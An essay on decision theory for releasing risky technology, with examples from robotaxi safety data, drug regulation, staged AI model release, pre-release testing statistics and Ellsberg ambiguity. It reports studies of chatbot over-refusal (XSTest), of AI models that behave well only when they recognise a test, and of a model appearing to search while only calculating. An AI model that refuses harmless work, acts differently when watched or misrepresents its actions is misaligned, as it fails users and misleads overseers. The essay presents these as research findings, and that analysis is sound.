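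The forecast was wrong about the start, since nobody could buy such a car in 2020. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service in Phoenix that year, but it covered only about 74,000 miles there without a driver. By 2024 it covered 20.9 million miles a year in Phoenix and 13.5 million in San Francisco. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) gives these figures and compares Waymo's crashes from 2021 to 2024 with those of human drivers in the same areas. Companies had to report even trivial bumps, whereas people often report nothing, so the researchers read hundreds of crash descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By that measure, Waymo's crash rate was 68 per cent lower than that of human drivers.

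Waymo's own figures are even better. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, a 2025 study by Waymo staff, covered 56.7 million miles and found 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. In September 2026 Waymo reported 82 per cent fewer injury crashes over 270 million miles and estimated that 841 crashes had been avoided.

That comes to about 3.1 injury crashes avoided per million miles. A company that had planned to add 100 million driverless miles over the next year could estimate that a month's delay would lead to about 26 more injury crashes. This assumes that each driverless mile replaces a human one, which overstates the benefit because robotaxis also drive empty between passengers. The estimate also applies only to the kind of driving it is based on, which is on city streets that the company has already mapped (Quartz,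 2026). Most other operators publish little or no mileage, so nobody can calculate comparable rates for them.

The data are good evidence that delaying cars like Waymo's leads to more deaths and injuries. They are weaker evidence that Kalra and Groves were right to favour early release, because Waymo's cars are far more than 10 per cent safer than human drivers, and nobody knows how cars that were only slightly safer would have fared. The backlash that Kalra feared did happen. Teoh and colleagues recount that Uber's programme shut down after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, and that Cruise's shut down after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

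### Refusing harmless requests

Refusing to answer is a small-scale form of caution in a chatbot. Researchers measure how often a chatbot refuses needlessly by writing harmless requests that look like harmful ones and counting the refusals. XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues released in 2023, has 250 such requests, including a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). It also has 200 requests that a chatbot should refuse, because otherwise a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

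The refusal rate on such a list is not the rate that ordinary users meet, since the requests are there because they are easy to misread. To price refusals, a developer needs the rate among real harmless requests and the cost of each refusal. Suppose people make a billion harmless requests a day and the chatbot refuses one in a thousand. If each of the million refusals costs the user two minutes to rephrase the question, the total is about 33,000 hours a day. The average hides the worst cases, though. Someone who asks how much of a medicine is too much may not have two minutes, or may not ask again. (False alarms from the systems that monitor a chatbot have similar costs.)

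### When waiting buys information

Delay can also be worthwhile. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, analysed irreversible choices, such as building on a natural area. A planner who waits can still build later, but one who builds now can't respond to later evidence that the land was worth more untouched. The value of keeping that choice open is often called option value. A planner who compares only today's average estimates will miss it and build too readily.

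The losses in the next table are invented. A system has a 2 per cent probability of being dangerous and a 98 per cent probability of being sound. Nobody can undo a full release. A three-month wait has a loss of 1.

| Plan | Sound | Dangerous | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release fully now | 0 | 200 | 4.00 |
| Wait; tests reveal any danger; then release or hold for good | 1 | 10 | 1.18 |
| Wait; tests reveal nothing; then release fully | 1 | 201 | 5.00 |
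| Stage for three months; use reveals any danger; then release fully or withdraw | 0.3 | 18 | 0.65 |

Three months of informative tests lower the expected loss by 2.82 compared with releasing now. Three months of uninformative tests raise it by 1, because the developer still releases the system, but later. A staged release is better than either if limited use would expose the danger and the developer could then withdraw the system. It is still better than informative tests as long as its loss in the dangerous state is below about 44. If a staged release were as hard to undo as a full one, its expected loss would be about 4.3, and waiting for the tests would be much better.

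A developer who proposes to wait should be able to say what they expect to learn and how, because some faults show up only in use. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) describes late-stage drug trials that involve between several hundred and 3,000 adults. A side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 has only about a one in four chance of appearing in a trial of 3,000. Of the 548 new drugs that the FDA approved from 1975 to 1999, 45 later received its most prominent safety warning and 16 left the market. Delaying those drugs for another year without giving them to more patients would have revealed few of the problems.

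Viscusi and Zeckhauser conclude that a regulator who can learn from use should prefer an uncertain risk to a well-known one of the same average size. Suppose one drug is known to kill one patient in 1,000, and another is equally likely to kill none or two in 1,000. The average risk to the first patients is the same, but doctors can keep using the second drug if it turns out to be harmless and stop if it doesn't. Viscusi and Zeckhauser think the FDA avoids uncertain risks instead. Their advice suits harms that come one patient at a time, but it is much less suitable where the first bad result could be a catastrophe.

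Learning from use also requires someone to act on what they learn, with a repair that works. Waymo's cars sometimes drove past school buses with flashing red lights, and the company recalled its software in December 2025. It said it had updated every affected car by November 2025. Most of the incidents now under review happened after that, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), and in November 2026 the regulator began to investigate whether the repair was adequate.

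The Swedish mammography trial provided much of the benefit of waiting without all of the delay. Researchers began enrolling women in April 2021 and published the results on interval cancers in January 2026. A hospital that held out for those results waited nearly five years, but half the women in the trial had AI-supported screening from the start.

### Faster growth and longer lives against extinction

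Economists and philosophers have applied the same reasoning to AI as a whole, with extinction as the possible harm. The economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), considers a society that can use AI to grow faster but runs a constant risk of extinction for as long as it does. If consumption per person is c, its value to people is u(c), the extra growth rate is g and the yearly risk of extinction is δ, the society should stop when

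u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. Suppose a year of life is now worth six years of consumption, and AI adds 10 per cent growth a year at a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction. The right side is then 10.

The answer depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, the society should go on for 40 years, until people are about 55 times as rich, and accept a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds half as much as the one before, it should stop after about four and a half years, at an extinction risk of about 4 per cent. In that case, even unlimited wealth would not justify a risk above one in seven. Few people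 could say confidently which assumption describes their own wellbeing, let alone everyone's.

Jones finds that people should accept much larger risks if AI also prevents deaths from disease, because an extra year of life does not lose its value the way extra money does. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped make the dangers of superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) widely known, builds his case on this kind of benefit. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of ageing or ordinary disease. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone builds such a system, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Clark (2026) quotes this reply in *Import AI 445*.

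The argument depends heavily on the pace of safety research, as a simplified version shows. About 0.75 per cent of the world's people die each year. If superintelligence would have saved them, delaying it by a year means that they die. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, the delay saves lives overall only if a year of safety research lowers that chance by more than about 0.6 percentage points. Bostrom's models add refinements, such as discounting later years and allowing for better health. Under many assumptions, the best policy in these models is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, which makes sense if safety research goes fastest once there is a finished system to study.

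Bostrom's result depends mostly on three assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would greatly extend lives if it went well. The second is that nothing else would do so soon. Bostrom accepts that if other medical advances were on the way, the best date could be considerably later, perhaps by 50 years. The third is that only people now alive count. He adopts this assumption deliberately, and in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he stresses that a full answer would have to consider other factors too. For someone who also counts the people who might live in future centuries, the deaths from a year's delay are far fewer than the lives that extinction would prevent. On that view, even a small reduction in the risk could justify decades of delay.

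### Harms nobody can count, and people who gain nothing

In most of these estimates, the benefits of deployment are easier to count than the harms avoided by caution. Waymo can compare its crashes with a benchmark, but nobody can count the attacks a developer prevented by not releasing a model, and a catastrophe that has never happened has no observed rate. An analyst who includes only measured quantities will in effect count these harms as zero, and caution will appear to have no benefit.

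FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an opinion piece from a free-market think tank, makes nearly the opposite complaint about drugs. When the FDA approves a bad drug, newspapers write about the victims who can be identified, but patients who die for lack of a good drug lie in an "invisible graveyard". Both complaints can be true. Regulators who dread news reports of harm may become too cautious, while analysts, who must estimate harms before they happen, have the least evidence about those that would be rare and very large.

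When the harm that a delay would prevent hasn't been measured, a developer can work out how large it would have to be to justify the delay. If delaying a robotaxi fleet by a month results in 26 more injury crashes, the delay is justified when the developer can expect the extra month of testing to prevent more than 26 crashes of similar severity. The developer only has to judge whether the number prevented would be above or below 26, not estimate it precisely. It is probably below 26 for a fault that a software update could correct within days, but it might well be above 26 for one that could make every car in the fleet ignore red lights at once.

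The person who bears a risk is often not the one who gains from it, and adding up the gains and losses cannot settle whether that is fair. In Viscusi and Zeckhauser's model, a drug raises a patient's chance of survival by i by treating the disease, but lowers it by r because the drug itself can kill. A patient who regards a death caused by the drug as w times as bad as a death from the disease will take the drug if i is greater than w × r. If w is 1.5, a 15 per cent chance of rescue balances a 10 per cent chance of dying from the treatment. Viscusi and Zeckhauser prefer to set w at 1, because a patient who wants to live should care only about the total chance of survival.

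That is persuasive for the patient, who faces both chances. Pedestrians haven't chosen to ride in a driverless car, but they benefit too if Waymo's figures are right, since its cars had 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. The victims of a fraudster who uses a chatbot may gain nothing from its release. If so, i is zero for them, and the trade is bad whatever the value of w. Compensation could help some of them afterwards, but restricting the features that fraudsters rely on may help more.

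## Weighing outcomes by probability when evidence is thin

A chooser who minimises expected loss needs a probability p(s) for each state s. The expected loss of option a is then

EL(a) = sum over s of [ p(s) × L(a, s) ].

Decision theorists call the criterion Bayesian when the probabilities are the chooser's own degrees of belief, revised as evidence comes in. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (2026) applies it to the routine decision of whether to launch a new policy or roll it back.

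Suppose a developer thinks the system in the running table has a 0.90 probability of being sound, 0.08 of being flawed and 0.02 of being dangerous. Holding loses 10 whatever happens. The other two options come to:

- Staged release: 0.90 × 3 + 0.08 × 6 + 0.02 × 18 = 3.54
- Full release: 0.90 × 0 + 0.08 × 20 + 0.02 × 200 = 5.60

The developer should stage the release. The dangerous state has only a 1 in 50 chance of occurring, but it accounts for 4 of the 5.6 points that full release loses, so unlikely disasters still count under this criterion.

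### Finding where the answer changes

Nobody could defend 0.02 against someone who preferred 0.015 or 0.03. The developer can often avoid that argument by working out the breakpoints, the probabilities at which two options have the same expected loss. Keep the flawed state at 0.08 and let d be the probability of danger, so that the sound state has probability 0.92 − d. The expected losses are then:

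- Hold: 10
- Staged release: 3.24 + 15d
- Full release: 1.6 + 200d

Full and staged release are equal when 185d = 1.64, or d is about 0.9 per cent. Staged release and holding are equal when 15d = 6.76, or d is about 45 per cent. Staged release is the best option between those values, so if the developer's advisers put the danger anywhere from 2 to 20 per cent, they can choose it without agreeing on a number.

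If their estimates run from 0.3 to 3 per cent, the disagreement does matter, and wrongly choosing full release is the worse mistake. Full release does about 3.9 worse than staging if d is really 3 per cent, whereas staging does only about 1.1 worse than full release if d is really 0.3 per cent. The developer should also vary the probability of the flawed state, which was held fixed. If it is more than about 18 per cent, staged release beats full release even when there is no danger.

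Suppose one adviser says 0.1 per cent, another says 5 per cent, and the developer thinks each is equally likely to be right. The relevant figure is the ordinary average, 2.55 per cent, because the expected losses are linear in d. That average favours staging. The midpoint on a scale of powers of ten, about 0.7 per cent, favours full release, but it gives too little weight to the higher estimate, which accounts for most of the possible harm.

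*The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) gives a less artificial example of a choice that can be made with rough estimates. It models a laboratory that can release a new model to everyone at once, or to defenders first, which leaves attackers one generation behind for a while. For each step from one model to the next, the researchers drew 150 sets of values for the uncertain inputs. Giving defenders early access was the best choice in 80 to 95 per cent of the draws. But every draw relies on the same assumptions about how attackers and defenders behave, so the agreement would mean little if those assumptions were wrong.

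Breakpoints also show the effect of higher stakes. Suppose the losses in the dangerous state were far larger than those in the running table, at 2,000 for staged release and 20,000 for full release.

| Losses if dangerous (staged, full) | Full release is best | Staged release is best | Holding is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 and 200 | below 0.9% | 0.9% to 45% | above 45% |
| 2,000 and 20,000 | below 0.009% | 0.009% to 0.34% | above 0.34% |

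With d at 2 per cent, staged release now has an expected loss of about 43 and full release about 402, so the developer should hold. Holding is also the minimax choice. The Bayesian developer, however, would change course if someone showed that the danger was less likely than about one in 300, so a critic knows to challenge the estimate of d. People can therefore justify great caution about catastrophic risks without minimax, provided the losses are large and their probability is small but not negligible.

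### What a pre-release test is worth

The value of a test is how much it lowers expected loss. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines this value assuming that the chooser makes the best possible use of the result. We can see why this assumption matters by returning to the original losses and the earlier test, which flags 80 per cent of dangerous systems and 5 per cent of others.

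| Plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Staged release without a test | 3.54 |
| Hold after a flag, otherwise staged release | 3.74 |
| Hold after a flag, otherwise full release | 2.97 |
| Staged release after a flag, otherwise full release | 2.77 |

The plan in the second row is worse than not testing, though it sounds prudent. Out of 1,000 systems like this one, the test would flag 65, of which only 16 would be dangerous. A flag therefore raises the probability of danger from 2 per cent to about 25 per cent, which is still too low to justify holding. A clean result lowers it to about 0.4 per cent, low enough for full release. The plan in the last row is best, and the test is worth about 0.77. If the money and delay involved in running it would outweigh that, the developer should skip it. Even a test that always revealed the true state would be worth only 2.86.

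With the higher losses, the same test has no value because the developer would hold whatever the result. Even a clean result leaves a 0.43 per cent probability of danger, above the 0.34 per cent breakpoint. If the test missed fewer than about 16 per cent of dangerous systems, rather than 20 per cent, the developer could stage the release after a clean result. A test that missed 10 per cent would lower the expected loss from 10 to about 7.7. An imperfect test can therefore be useful, which it could not be under minimax, and the developer can calculate how good it has to be.

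### What clean test results can support

All of this needs probabilities, and for AI harms they come from a few kinds of evidence. Developers most often have tests in which nothing went wrong. If a system fails at a rate p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives a 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

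With no failures in 3,000 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were any higher, 3,000 trials would pass without a failure less than one time in 20. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same formula to a simulated robot and finds that about 45 clean runs are enough to show, with 90 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is below 5 per cent. Showing that a harm is rarer than that takes far more runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, and calculates that even if a model fails on none of them, the limit is 0.57 per cent, or about one in 174.

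The trials must be independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses the first will probably refuse the rest. Under a standard correction given by Kaur, if the prompts come in families of 25 and the results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample size is only about 29 per cent of the number of trials. The 3,000 trials then provide roughly as much information as 880 independent ones, and the limit rises to around 0.34 per cent.

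The limit also applies only if real use resembles the trials. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real chatbot queries and found that the prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Kaur acknowledges that ordinary queries may be the wrong comparison for a test of deliberate misuse, but nobody has published a large collection of real attacks to use instead.

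Even a valid limit only bounds how often a system fails, whereas d is the probability that the system is dangerous. To estimate d from the test results, the developer must also specify how much more often a dangerous system would fail the test. Suppose a dangerous system gives a harmful answer to one test prompt in 1,000 and any other system to one in 2,000. After 520 clean answers, the odds of danger are 0.77 times what they were, and d falls only from 2 to about 1.55 per cent. Full release becomes the better option after about 1,700 clean answers.

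A more probing test can do this much faster. Kaur imagines a team of attackers who would succeed against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. One failure by that team is as informative as about 4,400 clean answers from a set of prompts with the rates above. A team with the same success rate against dangerous models but an 85 per cent success rate against acceptable ones would be much less useful. Developers can measure a team's success rate against dangerous models by letting it attack a model known to have the dangerous ability, but Kaur found that they rarely report this figure.

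### Simulated use and unseen failures

OpenAI has tried to make its tests resemble real use by basing them on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations from earlier releases and had the new model write the next reply. They counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in those replies and, after release, counted them again in real use. Most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. The worst prediction, which was too low by a factor of 21, was for how often the model would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have done a search. The researchers expected this 1.7 times in 100,000 replies, and it happened 35.2 times.

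Simulated conversations are also harder for an AI system to recognise as tests than conventional tests are. A system asked to tell tests from real conversations labelled at least 98.9 per cent of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would therefore have less opportunity to mislead the developer. On average, though, the simulation predicted rates of misbehaviour about as well as a forecast that nothing would change from the previous model. It was more useful for misbehaviour whose rate had changed by half or more, where it beat that forecast in 8 of 11 categories.

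An error of a factor of five may not matter when the breakpoints differ by a factor of fifty, as they do for staged release in the running table. Rare catastrophes are harder to estimate. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million.

Some failures will be of kinds that nobody has seen yet. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations. If 12 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 3,000 sessions, the chance that the next session shows a new kind is about 12 in 3,000, or 0.4 per cent. But a developer who checks this estimate every day and stops testing the first time it is low enough will sometimes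 stop because of luck. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derive an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often the developer checks and whenever they stop. The limit applies only to how often new kinds of failure appear and doesn't cover how severe they are.

Such guarantees can easily sound stronger than they are. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which develops similar limits for AI agents, warns that they depend on assumptions that audits do not test, and that different assumptions can produce substantially different results.

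### Incident records, experts and forecasters

Records of past harm can provide a starting point for estimating harm from misuse. For each kind of attack, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success, then subtracts the harm that would have happened without AI. For cybercrime, it starts from an estimate of about 500 billion dollars in damage a year (range 100 billion to a trillion). Victims reported only 16.6 billion dollars of losses to the FBI in 2024. If a new model increased cybercrime by 1 per cent, the extra damage would be 5 billion dollars a year based on the paper's estimate, or 166 million based on the losses reported to the FBI.

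Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs for success rates and forms of access as illustrative. They conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any numerical threshold for biological attacks.

When records are lacking, analysts ask experts for estimates. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts make estimates alone, discuss them as a group and then revise them, and the analysts combine the revised figures. This procedure is meant to reduce overconfidence. Suitable experts are scarce, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) used human experts for only one of its risk models and language models to simulate experts for the others. It also acknowledges that no objective data link a model's benchmark score to the extra harm the model would enable, so the experts have to estimate that link.

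Their answers can still indicate the size of a risk. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters estimated the yearly risk that people cause an epidemic with 100,000 deaths. The median expert said 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* suggests that AI might raise the yearly probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing those deaths by the 0.85-point increase in probability gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A reader who doubts the 12,000 can dispute this average death toll as well as the probabilities.

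Researchers have checked forecasts of this sort against at least one trial, which compared people doing laboratory work with the internet alone to people who also had a language model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the median virologist predicted results of 30 per cent for the first group and 40 per cent for the second. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, predicted 8 and 16 per cent. Their predictions were much closer to the actual results, but they too overestimated how much the language model would help. The groups were small and this is only one trial, but it suggests that a developer should not ask only specialists, and that the experts' 1.5 per cent could be too high.

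### When a tiny probability decides everything

Expected loss can also let one far-fetched state determine the choice, much as minimax does. Suppose someone proposes a further state with a probability of one in a billion, in which staged release loses a trillion and holding still loses 10. That state adds 1,000 to the expected loss of staged release, which is enough to favor holding. Nobody could refute the probability by testing, since it would take about 3 billion clean trials to bring its upper limit down to one in a billion.

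A Bayesian can reply that the analysis should include far-fetched states that favor release as well as those that count against it. Perhaps the system, if released, would help stop a pandemic that nobody else could stop. If there is no more reason to expect one disaster than the other, they roughly cancel out. If there is more reason to expect one, the choice depends on that reason, which people can examine. The chooser can also ask whether a loss of a trillion makes sense on a scale where holding back a useful product loses 10.

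Ignoring every probability below some cutoff is a simpler remedy, but the result depends on how finely the decision-maker divides the states. With a cutoff of one in 100,000, a risk of one in 10,000 would be ignored if someone split it into a hundred equally likely scenarios, because each would have a probability of one in a million.

None of these replies is fully satisfying, because it is hard to show that two unimaginable disasters are equally likely. Still, the problem arises less often in AI than critics think. An estimate of 1.5 per cent a year may be wrong, but it is not tiny, and people insure their houses against much smaller risks.

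### Whether cost-benefit analysis suits AI at all

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, raise the broader objection that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, and that it handles effects on public goods and unquantifiable harms poorly. Other industries often set limits on risk instead. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators consider the annual risk of death per plant unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

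Such limits require better probability estimates than the running table does. An engineer relying only on failure-free trials would need about 3 billion hours of them to show that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours, whereas a developer using the table only has to judge whether d is above or below 0.9 per cent. Someone also had to weigh costs and benefits to choose a limit of one in a billion rather than zero, because only grounding the aircraft would bring the risk to zero. Fixed limits do have the practical advantage that a company can't relax them when it finds that its product is more profitable than it thought.

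The complaint about harms that nobody can quantify is harder to answer. A Bayesian can try a wide range of values for, say, damage to public trust and see whether the choice changes. Often it won't. But some people think no amount of convenience could make up for violating someone's rights, and they would reject any value in that range. They can first rule out the options that violate rights, then compare the expected losses of the rest. That is reasonable, but it means expected loss is not the only criterion.

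### Invented precision

In their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the probabilities themselves. They criticize speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification", in which a guess gains authority because it is stated as a number. Ziosi and colleagues likewise warn that a single score can hide uncertainty and create a false sense of precision.

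Bayesians usually reply that a developer who declines to state probabilities still relies on them, because any choice, including the minimax choice to hold, implies a range for them. Stating the range at least lets others dispute it. The developer can also avoid most of the false precision by publishing the probabilities at which its decision would change instead of a single estimate.

This is a good answer to someone who would rather decide without numbers, but a weaker one to someone who asks why the developer believes the probability is 2 per cent and not 0.2. With the higher losses, lowering it from 2 to 0.2 per cent changes the decision from holding to staging. Williams and colleagues could compare their forecasts with what happened, and so can anyone who predicts common misbehaviour, but nobody can do this for a catastrophe that has never occurred. Dominitz and Manski think that even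 in ordinary survey research, analysts commonly have little credible basis for choosing one prior over another. A developer in that position could keep every prior that seems reasonable, but would then need a rule for choosing when those priors lead to different decisions.

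## Acting when the probabilities are disputed

Rules for choosing with a set of priors grew out of a puzzle about coloured balls, which Daniel Ellsberg described in his 1961 paper *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball at random, and a winning bet pays $100. People choose first between betting on red and betting on black, and then between betting on "red or yellow" and betting on "black or yellow".

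| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Red | exactly 1/3 |
| Black | anywhere from 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | anywhere from 1/3 to 1 |
| Black or yellow | exactly 2/3 |

Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Each preference seems sensible by itself, but no single assignment of probabilities fits both. Let r, b and y be the probabilities of the three colours. Someone who chooses by probabilities and prefers red to black must think r > b. If they also prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", they must think b + y > r + y, so b > r. Changing the prize doesn't remove the contradiction, because all four bets pay the same.

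Plain minimax doesn't explain the answers either. Every bet can win $100 or nothing, so someone who looked only at the worst outcome would be indifferent between them. People seem to prefer bets whose chances they know, and they will accept a slightly lower chance of winning to get them. Many of Ellsberg's respondents would still bet on red after someone had removed one red ball.

The answers violate the "sure-thing principle", on which Savage had built much of his case for expected utility. Under this principle, if two options give the same result in some state, that result should not affect the choice between them. A yellow ball loses both bets in the first pair and wins both in the second, so anyone who prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Ellsberg reported that several people who had felt committed to the principle, including Savage, thought it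 over and still kept their answers.

### Who avoids ambiguity, and when

Ellsberg gathered his answers informally, but later experiments have mostly produced similar results. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) reports that 80 per cent of participants in an experiment Yoram Halevy published in 2007 were ambiguity-averse. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) calls the phenomenon ubiquitous.

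Ambiguity aversion varies across people and situations. A minority of Ellsberg's respondents preferred the ambiguous bets, and in some experiments about losses rather than gains, most people prefer them. Craig Fox and Amos Tversky found in 1995 that people avoided an ambiguous bet when they could compare it with a clear one, but the aversion largely disappeared when they judged each bet separately. *Trusting Human Versus Machine Predictions as a Decision Under Ambiguity* describes a laboratory experiment in which people deciding whether to trust a financial forecast sought ambiguity to a similar degree whether the forecast came from a human analyst or machine learning.

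A release board's attitude to ambiguity may therefore depend on how its staff present the choice. A memo that lists "hold, with a known loss of 10" beside "release, with unknown risks" encourages the board to compare a known option with an unknown one, which brings out ambiguity aversion.

### Choosing by the worst reasonable prior

In 1989 Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published what became the most popular model of these choices, maxmin expected utility. The chooser keeps a set C of priors instead of a single one. They work out each option's expected loss under every prior in C, note the highest figure for each option, and pick the option whose highest figure is lowest:

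min over a of [ max over p in C of ( sum over s of p(s) × L(a, s) ) ].

The rule is called "maxmin" because Gilboa and Schmeidler counted gains rather than losses. In the urn example, C contains every prior in which red has a probability of 1/3. The lowest chance of winning is 1/3 for red, 0 for black, 1/3 for "red or yellow" and 2/3 for "black or yellow", so the rule chooses red over black and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow", as people usually do.

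We can apply the rule to the running table by holding the probability of the flawed state at 0.08, as before, and letting the probability of danger, d, vary over a range. The expected losses of staged and full release both rise with d, so each is greatest at the highest d in the range.

| Priors in the set | Hold | Staged release | Full release | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d is exactly 2% | 10 | 3.54 | 5.60 | Staged |
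| d from 0.1% to 5% | 10 | 3.99 | 11.6 | Staged |
| d from 0.1% to 60% | 10 | 12.24 | 121.6 | Hold |
| Every possible prior | 10 | 18 | 200 | Hold |

The last row, which also drops the assumption about the flawed state, is plain minimax. An average of several losses can't exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when the prior puts all its weight on the worst state. Minimax is therefore the special case in which the chooser rules out no prior, and the Bayesian criterion is the one in which they rule out all but one. Ellsberg thought that complete ignorance, the condition for which textbooks prescribed minimax, was rare or nonexistent. Even in his urn, people know that a third of the balls are red.

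In this table, the developer compares only the top of the range with the earlier breakpoints of about 0.9 and 45 per cent. A single adviser who says 60 per cent can therefore change the decision to holding, however many colleagues disagree, if the developer accepts that estimate as reasonable. Under this rule, people argue about which estimates to admit instead of which probability is right, and a determined pessimist has just as much reason to keep arguing.

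A developer can reject some options without deciding how to treat ambiguity. If d is between 0.1 and 5 per cent, staged release has a lower expected loss than holding under every prior in the set. Whether full release would be better still depends on the prior. The economist Truman Bewley proposed that a chooser should leave the status quo only for an option that is better under every prior. A developer who starts from holding and follows Bewley would stage the release, but would not go on to full release, because it is worse than staging whenever d is above 0.9 per cent.

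### Giving the worst case only some weight

Maxmin expected utility can't describe people who seek ambiguity, and many choosers will find it too pessimistic. A mixed rule, which adapts an idea of the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes the highest and lowest expected losses of each option and averages them, with weight w on the highest:

score = w × (highest expected loss) + (1 − w) × (lowest expected loss).

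When d is between 0.1 and 5 per cent, the expected loss ranges from 3.255 to 3.99 for staged release and from 1.8 to 11.6 for full release. Giving weight w to the highest expected loss and 1 − w to the lowest produces scores of 3.255 + 0.735w for staged release and 1.8 + 9.8w for full release. Full release scores better if w is below about 0.16, which requires a good deal of optimism. In Ellsberg's urn, someone with a w of 0.5 would be indifferent between red and black. Someone with a w of 0.3 would prefer the ambiguous bet on black but would still choose staged release.

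Ellsberg himself proposed using a weighted average of the worst case and the chooser's best estimate. Suppose the developer's best estimate of d is 0.5 per cent, with the same range around it. On that estimate alone, full release is better, with an expected loss of 2.6 against 3.3 for staging. If the developer gives the worst case more than about 9 per cent of the weight, staging is better. Ellsberg expected people to reduce this weight as they gained confidence in their estimates, so good tests can gradually move a cautious developer towards full release.

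Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's smooth model, published in 2005, takes account of how plausible each prior is. The chooser proceeds in four steps:

1. List the priors and give each a weight for its plausibility.
2. Work out the option's expected loss under each prior.
3. Transform each of these expected losses with a function φ that curves upwards, so that large ones count more than in proportion.
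4. Average the transformed figures using the weights, and choose the option with the lowest average.

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the right value of d is 0.1 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it is 5 per cent. Full release has the lower average expected loss, at 2.78 against 3.33 for staging. If φ squares each expected loss, the average is 11.1 for staging and 16.4 for full release, so the developer should stage the release. If φ were a straight line, the model would give the same answer as the Bayesian criterion. The more sharply φ curves, the closer the model comes to maxmin expected utility over the listed priors.

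With the smooth model, the chooser can give a far-fetched prior a small weight so that it doesn't dominate the decision. But a developer who couldn't defend a single prior must now defend a set of weights and a curve. Robust satisficing, another response to ambiguity, requires neither. The developer instead works out how wrong an estimate could be before the result became unacceptable.

### Whether ambiguity aversion is a mistake

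A Bayesian can object that giving the worst case extra weight counts it twice, because the best estimate already includes the bad possibilities. Ellsberg imagined a chooser replying that their best estimate rested on little evidence. They would rely on it in a bet for pennies, but if the stakes were large, they would also want to know how much they could reasonably expect to lose.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think this answer stops being attractive once a person makes several choices in a row. Suppose someone plans to bet on "black or yellow", and learns before betting whether the ball is yellow. If it is, they win either way. If it isn't, revising each of their priors puts the chance of red between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3, so the maxmin rule now favours red. They drop their plan in the only case where it matters, and in effect end up with "red or yellow", the bet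 they had rejected.

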